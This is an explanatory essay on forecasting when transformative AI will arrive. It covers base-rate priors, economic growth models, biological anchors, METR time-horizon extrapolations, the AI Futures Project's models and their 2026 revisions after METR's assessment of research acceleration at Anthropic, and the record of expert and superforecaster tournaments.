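The model unrealistically treats research as a series of identical lottery draws. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the framework, called the framework useless because there is no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. But a first-trial chance of 1/*m* means an even chance of success within *m* − 1 trials, and people can at least argue about whether 299 years is a sensible median. Davidson also tested versions in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs. When he kept the chance of success within the first century the same, the estimated chance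 of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%. These versions assume nothing about how many breakthroughs remain. If someone knew that three independent ones were still missing, even Laplace's optimistic 20% would fall to 0.8%.

### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many reference classes, and no formula determines which one to use. Davidson's reviewers proposed several others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the long gap between Charles Babbage's designs and working computers. A forecaster who grouped AGI with immortality would give it a much lower initial probability than one who grouped it with powered flight.

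Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* discusses a more extreme case, the claim that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 candidate centuries, so the starting probability is at most 1 in 1,000. If civilisation could last for billions of years, the probability is below 1 in 10 million. But someone who expects civilisation to start spreading across the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries could give each of them about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the century when that starts. The highest and lowest of these starting probabilities for the same century differ by a factor of 10,000.

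Narrower reference classes don't solve the problem, because the more closely cases resemble AGI, the fewer there are. Davidson had his best data on mathematical conjectures, the class he thought least relevant. The sensible response is to use several classes and publish the spread of results, since a forecaster who reports only one may have picked it because it gave the answer they already believed.

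### Growth as an outside view

Another outside view comes from the growth of the world economy. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which raised output and allowed the population to grow further. This feedback makes growth speed up as the economy gets larger. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the second takes 50 and the third 25, so output would become infinite after 200 years. Since that can't happen, the date is best read as a sign that growth would speed up explosively until something stopped it.

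Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied this pattern over many millennia. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, his model gave a 50% chance that the world economy would be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, sets out the model in technical detail and finds an explosion "all but inevitable", with a median year of 2047. Most of the historical observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. A well-calibrated model would have only about a fifth of them in that range, so this one may allow for more randomness than the record shows.

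The last century doesn't fit the pattern well. A 2021 report from Open Philanthropy found that growth had been roughly constant since about 1900. It attributed this to the fall in birth rates that began around 1880, after which richer societies had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people. AI that can replace human researchers could restore the feedback, because output could then pay for more AI systems to produce ideas.

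This explanation makes explosive growth more plausible, but it makes the growth curve less useful for predicting when AI will arrive. If the explosion depends on AI, the curve isn't independent evidence of the timing. Roodman also pointed out that a system whose growth rises with its size is unstable and could collapse instead. Karnofsky uses the growth record more modestly, to answer people who say that the world never changes that fast. He still thinks recent steady growth is a reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

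### The record of early predictions

Sceptics also often draw a base rate from past forecasts. They argue that people have always said human-level AI was close, so today's forecasters are probably wrong too. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined well-known predictions made before 2015 and judged that experts had a poor record of predicting dates.

The history is less repetitive than the sceptics suggest, however. A review by Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky summarises, found that expectations peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerate even that peak. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. This looks more like one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI than an endless series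 of false alarms. (Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy at the time and discloses this.)

The record of failed AGI forecasts is a good reason to distrust a confident date that comes without an argument. It is weaker evidence about whether AGI is near, because people will make premature forecasts of any technology they want badly enough. Davidson's formula already includes every year in which AGI failed to arrive, so lowering its result further just because people had predicted AGI for some of those years would count the same evidence twice.

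### When to move away from the prior

Davidson's method has no track record of its own. He wanted to test it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that for later. The forecasts for 2036 can't be checked yet either.

The formula's biggest weakness is that it ignores progress in AI. It counts 2026 as one more failure, just as it would if AI had made no progress since 1956. Davidson left out progress deliberately, because he wanted a starting point that didn't depend on anyone's view of how close AI had come to AGI. He warned that this made the estimates for the next few years too high, since the systems of 2021 were far from AGI. But the omission can also make the estimates too low once AI improves quickly. Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate that improvement, while simple extrapolation of trends has done well.

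The case for using the prior is that it shows how strong other evidence must be to justify a higher forecast. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%, while Davidson's prior for AGI was about 13%. These correspond to odds of 1 and 0.15, so moving from the prior to Karnofsky's view would take evidence about seven times as likely if AI arrives by 2060 as if it does not. That is a lot to require, but detailed research could provide it, whereas hardly any argument could justify moving to 50% from a prior of 1 in 100,000.

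A forecaster should put most of the weight on evidence other than the base-rate prior when there is a reliable measure of the distance left and the speed of progress. For example, if the number of transistors on a chip has risen steadily for decades, a forecaster can extend the trend to predict when it will reach a given level, without using Laplace's rule. The prior is also a poor guide when an event would have obvious warning signs, as a large settlement on Mars would. AI has some measures of progress, but people disagree about how well they track the threshold that matters, so the prior still deserves some weight.

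A forecaster can use odds to update the base rate on new evidence. The 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years is odds of about 0.027. If the forecaster thinks recent progress is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds rise to 0.27 and the probability to 21%. If it is only three times as likely, the probability rises to about 7%. The multiplier should exclude any evidence already counted in the prior. For example, a forecaster who starts from the prior based on computing power can't use the growth of computing power as new evidence.

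## Modelling the path to transformative AI

Davidson's base rate depends on how many years have passed without AGI, but not on how much AI improved in that time. Timeline models include that improvement. The modeller picks a quantity that rises as AI gets better, such as the computing power used in training or the length of the tasks AI can finish, then estimates its current level, its growth rate and the level that would meet the threshold. Together these estimates give a date. Because all three are uncertain, modellers try a range of values for each and get a range of dates.

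The level that would meet the threshold is usually the hardest to estimate, because nobody has yet seen a system that meets it.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate from biology how much computation developers would need to train a transformative system with the methods of the time. She also tried to estimate when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, became the best-known timeline model of its day.

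If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is itself a loose estimate, it gets through about 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. That was her lowest starting point. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was a guess at all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution. Her other hypotheses concerned the training of artificial neural networks, and she gave each one a weight:

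| Hypothesis | What sets the amount of computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
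| Evolution | What nervous systems did over evolutionary history | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. "Horizon" here means how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that is learning to run a company might wait months. Each training example takes more computation when the horizon is longer, and going from one horizon range to the next multiplies the computation by about 1,000.

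The model is therefore a weighted mixture of rival, partial theories. For each year, Cotra calculated the chance that developers could afford the computation if a given theory were true, multiplied that chance by the theory's weight, and added the results. She did not average the requirements themselves because the theories can't all be right. Their highest starting point is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, and an average would give a requirement that none of them supports.

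Suppose, to use invented figures, that for some future year these chances are 90% for the lifetime hypothesis, 60%, 30% and 10% for the three horizons, 40% for the genome and zero for evolution. The overall chance is

0.05 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% + 0.30 × 30% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.10 × 40% + 0.10 × 0% = 31%.

Moving 15 points of weight from the medium horizon to the short one would give 35.5% from the same evidence. The weights are judgements that no experiment in 2020 could have settled.

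Cotra combined three trends to estimate how much computation developers could afford. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years or so until it hit a ceiling of 1% of a large country's GDP. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed about as often. Between 2025 and 2040, spending would grow 181-fold, while the price of computation and the amount needed would each fall by a factor of 64, so developers could afford about 740,000 times as much effective computation.

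The resulting median was about 2050. More aggressive settings moved it to about 2040 and more conservative ones to about 2080. In August 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the threshold. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, because the rest would soon follow. She had also come to think that training with short horizons was more likely to work.

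The best-known objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the computation used by a brain, or by evolution, hardly constrains how much an engineered system needs, because engineers will use different methods. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. The objection applies most strongly to the evolution and lifetime hypotheses. It is weaker against the network hypotheses, which also rely on measurements of how artificial networks learn, though they still take the network's size from the brain.

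Six years on, Cotra's forecasts for spending and the price of computation look good. Her large error was about algorithms, and it matters more than most of the argument over her comparisons with the brain. Relying mainly on one study of image recognition, she assumed that algorithms would get about 30% more efficient each year, while later estimates put the gain nearer 200%. Over six years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 5 and the second by about 730.

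### Extrapolating time horizons

By 2025, forecasters had a measure that did not rely on biology. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, timed skilled people on a set of software and reasoning tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models released since 2019. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

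METR gets this figure by fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the curve. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* the length of the task, the odds of success are about (*h*/*t*)^0.585. An eight-hour task therefore has odds of 0.74, or a 43% chance of success, and a 40-hour task has a 22% chance. The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% one because success falls off slowly as tasks get longer.

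METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If *d* is the doubling time, the horizon after *t* months is

*H*(*t*) = *H*(0) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The time needed to reach a given horizon is the number of doublings required multiplied by the doubling time, *d*. A working month is about 167 hours, or 35 times the Opus 4.5 horizon, which takes 5.1 doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 36 months, in November 2028. But the trend since 2024 has been closer to one doubling every four months, as the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Futures* noted when two new OpenAI models matched the faster trend in spring 2025. At that rate, the date is August 2027.

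The curve might also be steeper than an exponential. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so each doubling may be easier for AI than the one before. Suppose each takes 10% less time than the last. Then *n* doublings take *d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months, and the dates change as follows:

| Horizon to reach | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
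|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | November 2028 | August 2027 | April 2027 |
| One working year | December 2030 | October 2028 | November 2027 |
| 100 working years | November 2034 | January 2031 | July 2028 |

The shape of the curve makes a difference of only four months for a one-month horizon, but two and a half years for 100 years of work. The gap keeps growing at longer horizons because the total in the last column never exceeds 10*d*, or 40 months, however large *n* becomes. On that curve, AI passes every finite horizon by March 2029, much as output becomes infinite in the growth models of the previous section.

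The data are not enough to determine which curve is right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested candidate curves on results it had held back from the fitting. Three of its four measures showed that progress had sped up, and the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with "reasoning" models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. An S-shaped curve that levels off some way in the future also fits the past data, since the early part of such a curve looks exponential.

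The tasks may also not resemble real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the projections with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the real work is messier and the horizons much shorter. At 80% success, the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, so the comparison leaves out the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration.

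### The model behind *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a timeline model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. The other estimated when AI would max out a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases.

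Both versions used Monte Carlo simulation, the standard way to turn uncertain inputs into an uncertain date. A computer draws a random value for each input from the range the forecaster considers plausible. One run might use a doubling time of five months and a required horizon of two years. The computer calculates the date those values imply, then repeats the process thousands of times. If 3,000 runs out of 10,000 reach the threshold by the end of 2027, the model gives a 30% chance by then. The simulation works out what the forecaster's guesses imply together, which is hard to do in one's head, but it adds no new information. Any structural mistake in the model affects every run.

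In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model's structure, aimed mainly at the faster-than-exponential curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had used in a large share of the runs. The curve puts a fixed limit on the total time for all the doublings, so the starting point hardly matters. In the last column of the table above, AI passes every horizon within 40 months whether it begins at five hours or five seconds. A forecast from this curve therefore barely depends on how capable AI is today, which leaves it with little connection to the evidence. titotal also showed that the curve fitted past horizons badly, and that other curves fitted them at least as well but gave very different dates.

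Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but still thought doubling times would probably get shorter. He had never relied on the model entirely. It forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030 because he had allowed extra time for problems he hadn't thought of. That adjustment was sensible, but anyone who saw only the model's output would have missed it.

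The critique is right about the structure, and its lesson applies to any model of this type. Before trusting one, it is worth checking whether the answer changes when the starting value is changed by a factor of a thousand, and whether the model reproduces the present when run from a past date.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced the model. The new one simulates AI first taking over coding, then acquiring "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and finally improving itself with little human help. Throughout, human and AI labour combine with computing power to produce better algorithms, which make AI more capable and so increase the supply of AI labour. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the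 group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The group's thresholds each describe a choice that a company would make or a level of skill that AI would reach:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
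- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

All three concern capability. TED-AI would probably lead to transformative AI, but it would not meet Karnofsky's definition until it had changed the world.

The December model still used METR's horizons to define the capability required of an Automated Coder, but it was unclear whether the required horizon was a month, a century or something else. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other anchors in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which had been growing tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The other, which they preferred, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

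They also gave a short version of the uplift method that anyone can run by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, giving May 2028.

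Three inputs are few enough to show what a sensitivity analysis does. The forecaster changes one input at a time and records how far the answer moves:

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, not 2 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, not 2 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | September 2028 |

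The level that defines an Automated Coder caused many problems with time horizons, but it now hardly matters. Most of the uncertainty comes from something happening today, which is something of an improvement because people can measure it.

But they have not measured it well. The uplift of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff in April 2026, and the 1.04 is the bottom of a range from an experiment with software developers. METR (2026), which ran that experiment, called the results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who had the most to gain from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up.

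Kokotajlo was struck that the anchors based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence. The group also admitted that its members might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

The three authors also disagreed, although they had the same model and public evidence. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an interval from June 2027 to October 2070. All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

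### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

Less than three months later, the forecasts had changed a great deal. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its researchers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

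The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. As a rough check, if the causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026.

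A speed-up of 1.7 sounds modest next to an uplift of 4 or 20, but the two measure different things. Uplift measures how much faster people work, and people's work is only one of the inputs to progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of progress to the uplift it requires. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

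1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If algorithms normally supply half of it and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they normally supply two-thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore need 4 to 9 times the labour.
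3. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's final guess is an uplift of about 10.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at up to 12-fold, surprisingly close to tenfold. But METR considered those polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used a more objective measure, the eightfold rise since 2021–2024 in the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day. Under every model he tried, this rise implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, provided that the code was as good and as concise as before. That result is compatible with a tenfold uplift but doesn't establish one.

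Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* had reached a much smaller estimate by reasoning in the other direction. It started from a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering and estimated a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall progress, because each step from engineering to progress reduces the gain. Anyone who accepted that estimate would have thought a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress was very far off.

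### Filtering the runs

After the surprise, Lifland and colleagues made new forecasts partly by filtering the output of a Monte Carlo model. The model produces thousands of simulated histories, each with a value for the speed-up in November 2026. They discarded the histories that didn't match the observed figure and looked at what happened next in the rest.

Suppose that 2,000 runs out of 10,000 have inputs that make AI research automate quickly, and 8,000 have slow ones. By November 2026, 300 of the fast runs and 80 of the slow ones show a speed-up close to 1.7. Filtering keeps these 380 runs, or 3.8% of the total. The fast inputs, which had a 20% share before, now have a 79% share. This is the same updating with odds that earlier sections described, with the computer doing the counting. (These run counts are invented. The real model has many more inputs.)

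Lifland and colleagues ran several simpler methods beside it. They give these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report for themselves, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
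| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of self-improving software by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first row has two dates because one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs and the other doesn't. The fourth row has two because the date depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago.

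The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it includes feedback from automation, which most simple extrapolations leave out. In the typical surviving run, AI also had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because runs that had reached 1.7 by November had typically been accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 in May would imply.

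The agreement among these methods is less impressive than it looks in the table, because several of them draw on the same company's data. Filtering has the further weakness that the surviving runs combine unusual values of several inputs, while forecasters normally think hardest about the middle of each range. It also can't produce a history that the model didn't already contain, so if the model omits the real cause of the acceleration, the surviving runs match the observation for the wrong reasons and may be a poor guide to what follows.

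### What the surprise means

Even a good forecaster will occasionally see an event with a probability under 4%, but such an event is also what one would expect if the model were wrong. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the August model and thought there was a 20% chance that it was badly wrong, in a way that would make a 1.7-fold speed-up 30% likely. After the speed-up is observed, the model has a weight of 0.80 × 4%, or 3.2%, and the alternative has a weight of 0.20 × 30%, or 6%, so confidence in the model falls from 80% to 35%. The sensible response is to rely less on the model in general, including its filtered output.

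The old *AI 2027* model assumed that AI would speed up research substantially before it fully automated coding. The December 2025 model moved its dates back by years, largely because it weakened that assumption. METR's estimate then suggested that the speed-up was already large. Lifland and colleagues have looked for the source of the error in their inputs and equations, but describe that analysis as highly preliminary. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

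The observation may instead be wrong. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

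Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists the known limits of the public part. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. If the true acceleration is 1.3, at the low end of METR's range, and AI still accounts for 80% of it, the AI-driven part is only 1.3^0.8, or 1.23. That is barely above the earlier estimate of 1.15 to 1.2 and would hardly be a surprise. METR also thought its figure could understate future acceleration if AI takes over more of the research.

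Better measurements may not arrive soon. METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Even so, the forecasts moved a long way. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. By 10 November every forecaster in the update thought it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and their chances for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people are taking them too far. Many of the revisions seem to him to be late reactions to evidence people should have acted on months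 earlier, including the companies' statements about their own pace. If he is right, part of the jump corrects an old mistake and reflects little of what happened in the autumn of 2026.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings, then came to doubt the conclusions people were drawing from them. He thinks some of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training. His stronger point concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to AI that is better than top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI). The AI Futures Model treats this step as one more research problem, which automated researchers would solve quickly. Many people with long timelines expect it to be slow, because AI would need data from fields outside AI research, where results are harder to collect and judge. METR studied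 only how fast AI research was going at one company, so someone could accept its estimate, expect SAR in 2027, and still think TED-AI is many years away.

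## Asking experts, skilled forecasters and AI systems

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model but got dates more than two years apart because each supplied his own guesses. Every timeline model depends on somebody's judgement, so it matters whom a forecaster asks, how they ask, and how accurate such people's past forecasts have been.

### Whom to ask

AI researchers know how the technology works, but few have tracked the accuracy of their predictions about it. Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, though mostly on other subjects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* uses the term only for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Most of the questions in both contests were about geopolitics.

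In 2015, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Nobody knows how much of that advantage remains for forecasts 3,000 days ahead.

Forecasters with a good overall record can still be biased on a particular subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but in some very important areas the crowds consistently set probabilities too high or too low.

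Forecasters can also ask people inside AI companies, who see new systems before anyone else. They can ask AI forecasting systems too, which by mid-2026 were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

### How to ask

A good procedure keeps people's answers independent at first, then lets them learn from each other. Much of this approach comes from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s.

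1. **Independent answers.** Everyone answers alone, before seeing anyone else's number. If a senior person speaks first and the rest adjust towards them, ten answers may contain little more information than one.
2. **Ranges before best guesses.** People who name a best guess first tend to stay too close to it when they give a range. Asking for the low and high ends first makes them think about how they could be wrong. In LEAP's first three surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%, so best guesses alone would have missed about half of it.
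3. **Written reasons.** These show whether people understood the question. When 421 forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half, Epoch AI checked whether they had confused the current yearly rate with the total for the year. Of the 33 who gave reasons, nine clearly had the right measure in mind and two the wrong one. The other 22 were too vague to tell, which is a good argument for asking people to show their arithmetic.
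4. **Discussion.** People compare reasons, looking for misread questions and for facts that only one of them knew.
5. **Private revision.** Everyone answers again alone, so that nobody has to back down in public. The organiser keeps both sets of answers.

Suppose a planner asks five people for the chance that AI will pass a stated test of office work by 2035, and they answer 10%, 15%, 30%, 60% and 75%. When they explain their reasons, the planner learns that the person at 10% thought physical work counted and the person at 75% was including systems that exist only in a laboratory. After discussion, those two change their answers to 25% and 55%, and the others keep theirs. The median is 30% both times, but the second set is better because all five are now answering the same question. The people at 15% and 60% still disagree, and the planner knows why from the reasons they gave. If everyone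 had moved to 30% without anyone offering a new fact or argument, the planner should suspect deference and go back to the first set.

Organisers can pay forecasters for accuracy when the answer to a question will be known soon. For a question about 2100, they can instead pay forecasters for predicting what the others will say. This gives forecasters a reason to consider the arguments on all sides, but it also rewards skill at guessing the conventional answer.

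### A tournament with some results

The Forecasting Research Institute used most of these steps in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, and the institute paid them for giving persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

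Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion left both sides roughly where they had started. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more practical explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, forgetting the details in the meantime, and never getting to know a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another had wanted to set up calls. Small groups that talk live might learn more from each other, but the tournament didn't test that.

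The sample of specialists was also skewed. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI risk. One commenter noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on the AI results that actually occurred:

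| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four, yet across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Climate technology may help to explain this, because both groups were too optimistic about it and the specialists were further off. The specialists predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters were more cautious about new technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate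 than the specialists' for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But on average, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly enough to move an average participant ahead of five-sixths of the others. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. The questions suited these rules because many were about slowly changing quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

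The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-range views deserved more weight, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk. Short-run accuracy has therefore not helped to settle whose risk estimates to trust on AI, the subject on which those estimates differed most.

Long-range forecasts with known results are rare. Tetlock and colleagues scored some that ran for up to 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Astral Codex Ten calls the study the "lone bright spot" in research that otherwise covers short periods. It gives some reason to listen to specialists on long-range questions, though AI is very different from slow-moving subjects like national borders.

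The tournament's next batch of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%.

### Forecasts made since 2024

The LEAP panel began in June 2025, partly in response to the shortage of scored forecasts about AI. It started with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the industry. Of the 76 industry members, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

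AI has already passed two of the experts' median forecasts below, and by May 2026 it had nearly reached the third:

| Question | Median expert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

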